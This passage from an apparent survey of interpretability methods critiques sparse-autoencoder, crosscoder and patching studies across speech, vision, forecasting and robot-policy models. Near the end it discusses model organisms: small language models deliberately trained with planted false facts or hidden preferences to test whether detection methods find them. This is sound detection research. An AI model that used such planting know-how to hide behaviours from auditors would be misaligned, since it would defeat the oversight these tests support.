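Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Both are transformers, but Whisper learned from transcribed recordings and HuBERT by predicting hidden stretches of speech. Each SAE had 6,144 features. The researchers called a feature covered if some feature in the other dictionary had an IoU above 0.5 with it, measured over the frames of 500 recordings. These are their counts for read speech:

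| Layer | HuBERT, SAE with another seed | HuBERT against Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 (7%) | 50 (0.8%) |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 95 (1.5%) |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 65 (1.1%) |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 125 (2.0%) |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 180 (2.9%) |

Aparin and colleagues summarise the middle column by saying that over 50% of features recur across seeds. That holds for HuBERT on speech in two of the five layers. In the last layer, coverage drops to 30% on environmental sounds and 37% on music. For Whisper, they compare the finished SAE only with an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, which is a much easier test than comparing seeds.

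How much we can conclude from the right-hand column also depends on the middle one. In layer 1, few of HuBERT's features match those of another SAE trained on HuBERT, so their absence from Whisper is weak evidence that the models differ. In layer 10, 70% of the features recur with another seed but only 2% appear in Whisper, a gap too large for SAE instability to explain.

The method could still make the models look more different than they are, for two reasons. It compares layers with the same number, although similar features may appear earlier in one model than in the other. IoU is also sensitive to small delays. Suppose both models have a feature for the same sound, each active for four frames, but Whisper's starts two frames later, a delay of only 40 milliseconds at 50 frames per second. The two features are then both active in only two of the six frames where either is active, so their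 IoU is 0.33 and they don't count as a match. Searching neighbouring layers and allowing a shift of a few frames would address both problems. The same changes would help with Mamba, which tends to move information one token forward.

Aparin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training data and objective, which is plausible and fits the evidence from image models that the objective can matter more than the architecture. SAE features can still be useful for changing one model's behavior even if they have no counterparts in another. By adjusting 100 features in Whisper, they cut the rate at which it detected speech in non-speech recordings from 37% to 11%, while its word error rate rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%.

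Even well-matched features may differ in scope. Erasing the spoken letter "A" from an audio model's representation required removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary. The researchers note that in text models, removing a concept such as gender can take only a few dozen. One audio feature may therefore cover a much smaller part of a concept than one text feature, but a count of matched features would treat the two as equal.

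#### The model that was left out

The study began with a third model, EnCodec, which compresses sound. When Aparin and colleagues trained an SAE on the last layer of its encoder, the number of features that ever fired was about the same as the number of dimensions in the activation. They judged this not sparse enough and dropped the model. EnCodec was also the only one of the three not built mainly from transformer layers, since its encoder is convolutional with a small recurrent part.

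Aparin and colleagues succeeded on two of three speech models and failed on the only one with a different architecture. Because they excluded that model, anyone surveying SAE studies would count this one as two successes out of two. They do mention the exclusion and explain it in an appendix, which is more than many researchers would do.

Such omissions can hide the differences between architectures that a survey is meant to detect. Suppose SAEs give usable features in nine of ten transformers and four of ten other networks, and researchers publish only the usable ones. A survey of the published results would show 13 successes and no failures, and the method would seem to work equally well across architectures. More studies that omit failures would make this conclusion look firmer but no more accurate. A survey should therefore count all the models on which researchers tried a method, and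 papers should report the layer, the settings and the number of active features for every model they exclude.

It's also unclear why the EnCodec test failed. The result comes from one SAE on one layer, and its settings may have been wrong. Or the layer may use all its dimensions most of the time, as one might expect in a network that has to preserve the details of a sound, in which case the SAE's result was correct.

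### One dictionary for several models

The largest claims of shared features in vision come from joint dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained one with 6,144 features on the last layers of three image models. DINOv2 learned from images alone, SigLIP from images with captions, and ViT from labelled images. Each training step encodes one model's activations as feature strengths and trains the dictionary to reconstruct all three models' activations from those strengths. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so the models' activation vectors can differ in length.

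The researchers used two measures of whether features are shared. Firing entropy is 1 if a feature fires equally often in all three models, and over 1,000 features scored 1. But a feature can score 1 even if it fires on completely different patches in each model. The co-firing proportion is more informative because it gives the share of a feature's firings in one model that also occur in the other two on the same patch. It averaged 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP, so a feature that fires in one model usually doesn't fire in all three. About 100 features scored above 0.5.

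Thasarathan and colleagues also find that features which often fire together matter most for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 joint firings. Some of this correlation comes from defining importance as a feature's average strength over all inputs, because a feature that fires often will tend to have both a higher average and more joint firings. Comparing features that fire equally often would control for this.

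Another check compares the joint dictionary with an ordinary SAE trained on each model. Decoder similarity is a valid measure here because both dictionaries describe the same activations. With each feature limited to one partner, 23% of features matched in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in ViT, at a cosine above 0.5. Random directions gave no matches. Joint training may uncover concepts that separate training misses, as the researchers suggest, but two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds would also disagree on some features. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the unmatched features, 62 to 77% of the total, are new.

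#### Agreement by design

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, extended the idea to text. Their dictionary of 8,192 features, trained on captioned photos, covers DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. It scored 0.80 on a Jaccard-based measure of concept alignment, compared with 0.22 for the method of Thasarathan and colleagues.

Much of this difference comes from how SPARC selects active features. For each photo and caption, it adds the three encoders' raw scores for each feature, picks the k features with the highest totals, and allows only these to be active in any of the three. Suppose the raw scores for a bus feature are 9 from DINO, 8 from CLIP's image encoder and 0.1 from its text encoder. The total of 17.1 puts the feature in the top k, so it counts as active for the caption too, although its text score alone would have been too low to select it.

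When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues let each encoder choose its own features, but still trained them to reconstruct one model from another, 49% of features were active in only two of the three encoders. When the features were chosen jointly, none were. The joint choice makes sense for a search tool that finds photos from text, but the zero is not evidence that the models share concepts, because choosing jointly forces the same features to be active in all three encoders.

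Feature strengths can still differ between models, so they could be informative. But each model has its own encoder and decoder, and doubling a feature's strengths while halving the length of its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A strength of 2 in DINO may therefore not represent the same amount of "bus" as a strength of 2 in CLIP's text encoder. SPARC imposes something like configural invariance but does not test the higher levels of invariance.

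A fairer test of shared structure would compare how well a joint dictionary reconstructs each model's activations with how well that model's own SAE does using the same number of active features. The models can plausibly share a dictionary if the joint one does almost as well, but not if it does much worse, even if the features line up neatly. This corresponds to adding equality constraints in factor analysis and checking how much the fit worsens. Training the joint dictionary again on shuffled photo-caption pairs would provide the null.

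#### Reserving space for differences

Finding features that only one model represents poses the opposite problem. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used crosscoders, which are joint dictionaries that reconstruct two models' activations from one set of feature strengths. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the training error more. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other's reconstruction.

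They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. All the designs learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, which confirms the bias. The version with reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. However, it usually also mislabelled more shared or meaningless features as exclusive.

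A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B used 100 million pairs of activations for training. The two models split text differently, so the researchers first had to align the tokens. The reserved features included one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Strengthening either feature shifted its model's answers in the expected direction. Weakening the Qwen feature also had a clear effect, but weakening the Llama feature produced no interpretable change. Both models are transformers, so "cross-architecture" here means different model families.

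Because 5% of the dictionary is reserved for exclusive features, some features will be labeled "exclusive" in any comparison, even one between two copies of the same model trained with different seeds. As a separate check, Jiralerspong and Bricken translate a feature into the other model with a linear map trained without the crosscoder, and test whether it has the same effect on that model's answers. Reserved features failed this test more often than the most one-sided features in an ordinary crosscoder. This supports individual findings, such as the one about American exceptionalism, but the number of exclusive features still depends on how much of the dictionary the researcher reserves.

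### Does a forecasting model need a large dictionary?

SAE dictionaries have more entries than the layer has dimensions because their designers assume superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store three features along directions 120 degrees apart, and the network can read each one well as long as the other two are usually inactive. If a layer has enough dimensions for all its features, it doesn't need superposition, and a larger dictionary has no more features to separate, though SAE training will still assign directions to the extra entries.

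Yıldırım (*Superposition Is Not Necessary*, 2026) tested this assumption on PatchTST, the forecasting transformer that cuts a series into patches. He used a single-layer version, whose errors on most datasets were close to those published for a three-layer version. He trained SAEs on the hidden activations of its feed-forward network, with dictionaries 0.5, 1 and 4 times the number of hidden units. Then he replaced the activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the forecasting error.

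If the network relied on superposition, the largest dictionary should preserve the forecasts much better than the smallest. The average absolute difference between the two was 0.214 percentage points across eight datasets and four forecast lengths. On some datasets, the smallest dictionary had only 16 features.

Whether that is small depends on how much the feed-forward network contributes. In one of the 32 settings, removing the network altogether raises the error by only 1.2%, so no dictionary could have made much difference there. For road traffic at a forecast length of 336 steps, removing it raises the error by 12.3%. The smallest dictionary raises the error by 3.0% and the largest by 1.2%, or about 24% and 10% of what the network contributes. On the traffic and electricity data, which have the widest networks, the largest dictionary did better than the smallest in all eight settings.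 On the other six datasets, it did better in 14 of 24, about what one would expect by chance.

The advantage on traffic may not come from superposition. In that setting, the smallest SAE had on average 0.3 active features per token, so at least 70% of tokens had no active features and the SAE returned the same vector for all of them. Such an SAE could lose accuracy because it is too sparse.

Yıldırım's other evidence is weaker than his summary suggests. The abstract reports that large parts of the oversized dictionaries stayed inactive, but this happened only on the traffic data, at three of the four forecast lengths. Everywhere else, at most 7% of features were inactive. Making each of the ten most active features five times as strong moved the forecasts by 0.031 on average, which is small but not negligible compared with the model's own average errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on the same scale.

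He also argues that the hidden layer is a good place to look because it is the widest part of the network, where features should separate most easily. But that width also makes superposition least necessary, so failing to find it there is weak evidence that it is absent from the residual stream, which is half as wide.

#### A failed method or a correct negative?

For the six datasets with no consistent benefit, it seems more likely that the models lack superposition than that the test missed it. The SAEs worked in the ordinary sense, since they reconstructed the activations more accurately with a larger dictionary, and more features became active when Yıldırım lowered the sparsity penalty. The extra accuracy didn't improve the forecasts. But the study didn't apply the same procedure to a model expected to have superposition, such as a text model or a forecasting model with planted superposition.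 Without that comparison, the flat result could also come from a test that can't detect superposition.

Work on large pretrained forecasting models seems to suggest the opposite. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained SAEs on Chronos-T5-Large, with dictionaries eight times as large as the model's activations. Removing a single feature made the forecast worse in all 392 experiments. The paper concludes that every tested feature matters to the forecast and that the method transfers effectively to time-series models.

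One of his own results casts doubt on the first conclusion. In the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet removing all 200 together barely changed the error, from 3.59 to 3.58. Nearly all of the 2.37 probably comes from replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which happens in every experiment, and not from the individual features. Comparing each removal with the unaltered reconstruction, instead of the untouched model, would show what the feature itself contributes.

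The evidence is better in the middle of the encoder, where some features clearly affect the forecast. The median effect was 1.26 and the largest 38.61, a difference that no shared reconstruction error can explain. Removing 64 features together raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. The features' labels are less convincing. Mishra correlated features with artificial series and labelled 1,024 of them as detecting upward jumps and fewer than ten as detecting downward ones. It would be odd for a forecasting model to have so many more features for one direction, and the labelling method may be responsible.

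Other studies report positive results. *TimeSAE* (2026) reconstructs 79% of the variance in the activations of MOMENT, another pretrained model, with 99.9% of features inactive. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) finds features that follow coherent patterns over time.

These findings are compatible with Yıldırım's. Chronos has 1,024 dimensions per activation and was trained on many kinds of series, while his networks had 16 to 128 and were each trained on one dataset. A model trained on many domains may well need more features than it has dimensions. But Mishra's results don't show that Chronos uses superposition, because he used only one dictionary size and an SAE can find useful features even in a layer with enough dimensions for all of them.

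If a layer in a forecasting model uses superposition and the matching layer in a text model doesn't, or the reverse, dictionaries eight times as wide as each layer will separate real features in one and may split a few features into many near-copies in the other. The share of unmatched features would then partly reflect dictionary size. Researchers should therefore vary the dictionary size in both models first, and match features only at sizes where a larger dictionary still improves the model's output.

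## Applying the methods to robot policies and other acting systems

Unlike a traffic forecast, a robot's command changes the next input to the model that produced it, because the command moves the arm and often the objects in front of the camera. Roboticists call this model a policy. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). They take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", usually along with the robot's joint positions, and output movements. OpenVLA is a language model that outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5 and GR00T combine a vision-language model (the backbone) with a second network (the action expert), which starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a list of commands called an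 action chunk. In π0.5, a chunk has 50 commands. Most of the experiments below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each.

### One command and a whole episode

Suppose a patch pushes the robot's hand d = 1 mm too far to the right at every step, and the gripper misses the bowl if it arrives more than 10 mm off course. Let e_t be the error after step t, and c the share of this error that the policy corrects when it sees the next image. Then

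e_{t+1} = (1 − c) e_t + d.

Suppose the patch changes each command by 1 mm. If the policy corrects none of the resulting error (c = 0), the error reaches 30 mm after 30 steps and the grasp fails. If the policy corrects half the error at each step (c = 0.5), the error settles at 2 mm and the grasp succeeds. If the patch instead changes a single command by 20 mm and c is still 0.5, the error is below 1 mm five steps later and the episode succeeds, despite the much larger effect on that command.

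The effect on a command and the effect on success are therefore different constructs. The relation between them depends on c, a property of the whole policy rather than the patched component, so two policies can have equal step-level effects and opposite episode-level results.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, observed both kinds of mismatch. They replaced the activations of one layer at a time with an SAE's reconstruction. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. A small error can change one of OpenVLA's command tokens to a neighbouring value, and such errors add up over an episode. The robots that failed typically slowed almost to a stop, after which the image stopped changing and they did not start moving again. In π0.5, whose commands are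 continuous, the success rate stayed above 95% in every layer tested. The other kind of mismatch appeared when they amplified a single feature in π0.5's action expert by half. The robot lifted a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher than usual on two tasks, but all 50 trials still succeeded.

Policies with similar success rates can also move differently. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared seven policies on LIBERO. X-VLA and FastWAM succeeded in 95.8% and 95.3% of episodes, but X-VLA's commands had about 2.5 times as much acceleration as FastWAM's. Smoothness can't replace success as a measure, though, because a robot that hardly moves would also score as very smooth.

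### Whether robot models use their instructions

In October 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applied patching to the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The clean and corrupted inputs differed only in the instruction. The corrupted instruction was either empty or replaced part of the original with a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), the opposite direction ("right" for "left") or an object absent from the scene.

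The output metric came from the way action experts learn. If x_0 is the random starting point, x_1 the chunk of commands in a human demonstration, and v the change that the model predicts, the loss is

‖v − (x_1 − x_0)‖².

The patching effect is the change in this loss, measured over 10,000 moments sampled from recorded demonstrations. Reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, and an empty instruction also had a strong effect. Synonyms and absent objects had much smaller effects.

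Most of these results come from attribution patching, the faster gradient-based estimate. Exact patching on a subset of layers agreed closely with the estimates in GR00T (a correlation of 0.946) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in several π0.5 layers, restoring the clean activation clearly lowered the loss, while the estimate predicted almost no change, with the wrong sign. The layer map for GR00T is therefore credible, but the one for π0.5 needs exact patching throughout. The paper's conclusion that GR00T is more sensitive to language overall is doubtful because the π0.5 estimates are unreliable and because it compares raw losses from two models with no common scale.

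The loss measures distance from the original demonstration, so it rises both when a model correctly goes right instead of left and when its output is confused. The paper acknowledges that its results show influence but not understanding. Its experiments included no episodes, so it is unknown whether the effects are large enough to determine if a task succeeds.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran episodes with empty instructions in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. All ten tasks in the LIBERO Goal suite share a scene, so a policy can't identify the task from the image. In the LIBERO Object suite, the objects differ between tasks.

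| Policy | Object: normal / empty instruction | Goal: normal / empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% / 32% | 93% / 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% / 96% | 98% / 12% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous commands, hardly needs the instruction in the first suite but depends on it in the second. Yet linear probes could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in the late layers of all five VLAs in the study, even where the policy hardly needed it. Being able to read the instruction from a policy's layers also doesn't show that the policy interprets the instruction correctly. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 episodes.

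### Replaying one task inside another

In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and wrote them into the same policy during another. π0.5's movements then resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current task 99.6% of the time, compared with about half the time for random vectors of equal length. On a physical arm, this happened in 26 of 26 trials in one direction of transfer and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that π0.5 binds its movements to fixed coordinates.

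The experiment doesn't establish this, because the patch leaves the policy almost no chance to respond to the scene. It overwrites the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions and at every step. Only the final conversion into commands follows, without access to the camera image. Replaying saved commands would send the arm to the old position in the same way. Without the patch, the policy went to the object's new position, which counts against fixed coordinates, at least for moves of this size. Patching an earlier layer would be a better test because later layers could still use the new scene.

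The comparison between models also depends on the metric. GR00T followed the recorded task 57% of the time when measured by the direction of its commands, but only 6.7% when measured by the velocity of its hand. X-VLA's figure of 99.8% excludes near-ties, which made up 60% of its steps but only 0.3% of π0.5's.

### One SAE input per token or per chunk

Jin and colleagues cite the first version of the same paper for the claim that an SAE must process each token separately to preserve a policy's actions. The alternative is to average the activations over all the tokens in a chunk and train the SAE on the average. The revised version limits the claim to some architectures. These are the success rates when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations:

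| Policy | SAE on single tokens | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

Averaging over 50 action tokens removes the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. This made π0.5 fail, even though the SAE reconstructed the averages with an error of at most 5%. X-VLA did better with the average, but it is unclear why.

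The result also depends on how the reconstruction is put back into the model. When Grant and colleagues wrote it back as a residual, which keeps the part of the activation that the SAE misses, averaging no longer ruined OpenVLA-OFT. Residual write-back is therefore useful for editing a feature, but a policy that still works under it is weaker evidence that the SAE has captured what the policy needs. Single tokens are the safer default for a new policy, followed by a test on whole episodes before anyone interprets the features.

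### Behaviour, scene or training task

A feature that is active whenever a robot lifts a bowl could represent lifting, the sight of a bowl in the gripper, or a particular task from the training data. On a benchmark with a few fixed scenes, the three nearly always occur together.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, sorted features into general and memorised ones. They labelled a sample by hand and trained a classifier on statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active and how often it switches on. They classified the large majority as memorised. But the share of episodes also depends on the dataset. If only 10% of episodes involve a mug, a feature that responds to every mug is active only in those episodes and may look memorised.

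Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, attribute Swann and colleagues' result partly to averaging over tokens. They trained SAEs on single tokens and fixed a list of possible feature names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if the name was correct at least 90% of the time when the feature fired in new episodes. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included new starting positions and a task that the researchers had not used to train the SAE or choose the names. Some SAE features kept their names, but no single neurons, random directions or features from an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA did. This is good evidence that the features that kept their names aren't tied to one training task. It doesn't refute Swann and colleagues, because an SAE can contain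 some general features and still consist mostly of memorised ones.

#### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues avoided verbal labels when choosing features. Their method has four steps:

1. Reduce the path of the robot's hand to the few points needed to redraw it within a set error.
2. Group these points into events within each task, using the images, the robot's state and the time elapsed. Keep events that occur in at least half of the episodes.
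3. Score each feature by how closely its activity around an event resembles a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.
4. Switch off the highest-scoring features one at a time and run whole episodes.

In the last layer of OpenVLA, switching off one of the top five features lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Switching off features with high average activity lowered it to about 64%, and switching off random ones had no effect. Timing therefore helped identify the features that mattered in OpenVLA. In π0.5's backbone, switching off features lowered success by no more than 3 percentage points, however they were chosen. In its action expert, switching off features chosen by any of the three scores brought success close to zero in most layers, so the event score had no advantage there.

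Even in OpenVLA, the drop in success doesn't show that a feature represents its event. Features chosen for some tasks reduced success nearly as much on other tasks, which suggests they support movement in general. A binary success score also counts a missed grasp and a dropped bowl as the same failure. The bowl-lifting experiment had a more specific outcome, but one of its two successful features came from the random sample, so the event score wasn't needed to find it.

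#### Features that predict failure

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) looked for features in OpenVLA that predict failure while the robot can still recover. They estimated the chance of success at different moments by restoring saved simulator states and letting the policy continue from each one. The point of no return came when this chance fell to 10% or less and stayed there. Before that point, a predictor based on SAE features separated failures from successes with a score of 0.71, where guessing scores 0.5. At the strictest threshold, it caught 33% of failures in time and raised false alarms in 14% of successful episodes.

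Over all time steps the score was 0.81, but the predictor may partly be identifying the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a caddy and 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. On these two tasks, a predictor given only the task would score 0.84. The study's baseline had no input, so it doesn't rule this out, though comparing episodes within each task would. One feature is more convincing because 29 of the 30 episodes in which it was strongest failed, and those episodes came from four tasks. It was active when the robot stalled near its target. The researchers didn't change the feature to test whether it contributes to failure.

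Ahmed and colleagues also built a failure detector that uses only named features. In simulation with π0.5, it scored 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a detector using the full activations, and raised half as many false alarms. Its alarms came a median of 10 steps after the failure began, which suggests it responded to the failure rather than to an unusual scene. Explaining failures was harder. A language model given the record of named features identified the right type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

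They also tested whether the policies act through these features by holding one at a high value. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the labeled direction for 12 of 14 movement features. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the labeled axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the "+x" feature high reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The label was still accurate for reading the policy, and directions found by ordinary probes had the same reversed effect. A feature whose label transfers for monitoring can therefore have the opposite of the labeled effect when used for control.

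A third kind of test changes the training data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a feature in π0.5 that is active when a robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers retrained the model without the training signal from moments when this feature was strongly active, about 1.4% of the tokens. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The average rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds after removing the signal from random tokens. (The paper's text gives a rise from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds, from fewer trials.) The retrained robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Because the feature picked out recoveries across a large, varied dataset, it is unlikely to represent only one scene. But removing examples of recovery should weaken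 recovery no matter how the examples are found, so the experiment doesn't show that π0.5 uses this feature to recover.

### Reading a goal and then changing it

Evidence that a policy has an internal goal or plan is stronger if researchers can read it early, change it, and see the policy carry out the new one. Mai and colleagues did only the first of these. They classified a feature as predictive based partly on whether it resembled the model's later activations and stayed active over time. A feature for a bowl that stays in view for the whole episode could meet both criteria without predicting anything.

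*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* compared an SAE with a method whose features each span three dimensions, using MolmoAct2, another VLA. The instruction named one of two objects, and the researchers edited a few features at that noun to redirect the robot to the other object. In the first action chunk, the SAE edits reproduced 82% of the effect of patching the whole activation, and the three-dimensional edits reproduced 84%. The gap was much larger over whole episodes, where the robot put the other object in the basket in 45 of 60 trials with the SAE edits and 56 of 60 with the three-dimensional edits.

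This is better evidence of a goal than the replay experiment because the edit comes early in the network, so the policy still has to find the new object and work out how to reach it. The researchers also moved the objects and the basket before every trial, so a memorised path would have failed. Grant and colleagues found similar evidence by editing the backbone. Their edits restored the choice of goal without any instruction in four of five VLAs, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not.

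The same design would suit agents that play games or use software tools. If a probe on a game-playing agent predicts a move five turns ahead, researchers could edit the agent's activations so that the probe predicts a different move, then check whether the agent makes that move and changes the moves that prepare for it. An edit that changes only the next move might be acting directly on the output rather than through a plan.

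## Calibrating on models whose mechanism is known

Suppose patching gives the middle layers of a text model a score of 0.6 and those of an image model a score of 0.4. To find out how much of this gap comes from the method, a researcher can build the same mechanism into a text model and an image model and run patching on both. If these anchor models score 0.7 and 0.5, the method alone produces a gap of 0.2. This is as large as the original gap, so the original scores are no evidence that the first two models differ. This correction assumes that the method produces the same gap at every true value of what it measures, and checking that requires anchors with several different true values.

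*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to get models with a known mechanism, which are compiling a program into a network's weights and forcing a network to follow a given mechanism during training. Researchers also fine-tune ordinary models to show a chosen behaviour, but then they know only the behaviour, not the mechanism.

### Writing the weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that change each position separately become MLPs, and operations that select positions and average their values become attention heads. Every variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

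One program computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has two layers, each with attention and an MLP. The first MLP marks every "x", and the second attention layer averages the marks. The first attention layer and the second MLP contribute nothing to the output and are there only because every layer must have both parts, so a method that gives either of them a positive score is wrong.

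*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their weights, all for transformers. Supporting another version of the transformer only requires rewriting the compiler's last step, but supporting a recurrent network would also require replacing the attention blocks.

Language models can now write a network's weights directly, which provides models with known mechanisms for tasks other than text. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that GPT-6 Astra wrote to play the video game Breakout on a small grid. One has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Two of its units track the ball's direction, four predict where the ball will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks, so their true contribution to its moves is zero. Two language models independently translated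 the weights back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

Writing weights works less well when no simple rules solve the task. Astra's networks recognised only 50% of handwritten digits on average, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. Anchors for photographs will therefore need to be trained. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) offers a useful check for any network with written weights. One agent describes the model in at most 200 words, and a fresh session has to rebuild it from that description alone.

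### Training a network to follow a circuit

Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and their features don't overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs. They assigned each program step to a component of the network. During training, they ran the program on one input with a step's value taken from another input, made the same substitution in the network, and penalised any difference between the program's output and the network's.

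With the first penalty alone, components without an assigned step also learned to affect the answer, so Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the answer caused by swapping those components. They trained the 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the intended result on every validation example. The resulting weights were much closer to those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's were.

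The circuits are still an imperfect reference. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' activations with their averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they set activations to zero, others mattered too. They take this as a possible sign that the circuits aren't entirely accurate, though zeroing also puts a network into states it never normally reaches.

This way of planting a mechanism also favours some methods over others. The training directly optimises the results of swaps, which are a form of activation patching. The trained networks also had very small gradients, which may explain why a gradient-based search for circuits did poorly on them. Comparing patching with its gradient approximation on these models would therefore partly measure the effect of the training. The models also have too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. The two penalties don't require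 attention or text, so the same training could work for image or recurrent networks, but all 86 models are transformers that process short sequences.

### Planting the same behaviour in seven ways

In AI safety research, a model organism is a model that researchers train to show an unusual behaviour so that they can test whether a method detects it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on how the model organism was trained. They made 61 model organisms from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Some were trained to treat eight false facts about baking cakes as true, some to favour Italian food, and some to bring up submarines in military contexts.

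Szablewski and colleagues planted each behaviour with three kinds of data: pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, transcripts that show the behaviour, and documents that describe or imply it. They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six versions. A seventh, more realistic version put the preference pairs into OLMo's original post-training data, where they made up less than 2.5% of the total. They then adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the versions showed the behaviour about equally often.

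One of their methods applies the logit lens to the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, and adds up the probability of words related to the behaviour. These are the scores for the OLMo models that bring up submarines:

| Training | Responses with submarines | Score, second-to-last layer | Score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs within the original data | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
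| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs alone | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts alone | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The last-layer scores differ by a factor of 20 between models that behave almost alike. The choice of layer matters just as much, since the model trained on transcripts alone scores highest in the last layer and lowest in the layer before it.

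Other methods also gave widely varying scores. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their descriptions pointed to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% of the time for models that had learned the behaviour from another altered model's answers. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, SAEs scored above the noise level for only one of twelve Gemma models. Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the spread, because changing the order of the training data had little effect. However, Szablewski and colleagues could check this only for the cake facts, which were hard to detect in any version.

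Switching from OLMo to Gemma changed some of the rankings. For Italian food, activation oracles and steering ranked the training methods in a similar order on both models. For the cake facts, the order differed substantially, and for submarines the result was mixed. On both models, planting the behaviour within the original preference data gave the lowest or second-lowest score on these two measures in every family. Both models are text transformers of about the same size, so switching to a recurrent or image model could easily change the rankings more.

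A planted behaviour can therefore serve as an anchor only if the researcher plants it in the same way and to the same strength in both groups. These two conditions can conflict. With preference pairs alone and the same learning rate, OLMo needed 2,688 training examples to express the cake facts in 28.5% of responses, while Gemma reached 29.9% after 384. Training both models on the same number of examples would have produced behaviour of different strengths. The best compromise is to keep the type of data and the training objective the same, match the strength of the behaviour, and report how much training each model needed.

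Two versions of a model can also show the same planted behaviour through different mechanisms. One may represent an interest in submarines with a single direction that is active in every context, and another with a direction that is active only in the context of war. Even a perfect method would then score them differently, because their mechanisms differ. A planted behaviour is therefore a weaker basis for calibration than a compiled program or a trained circuit.

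### Equal mechanisms without a description

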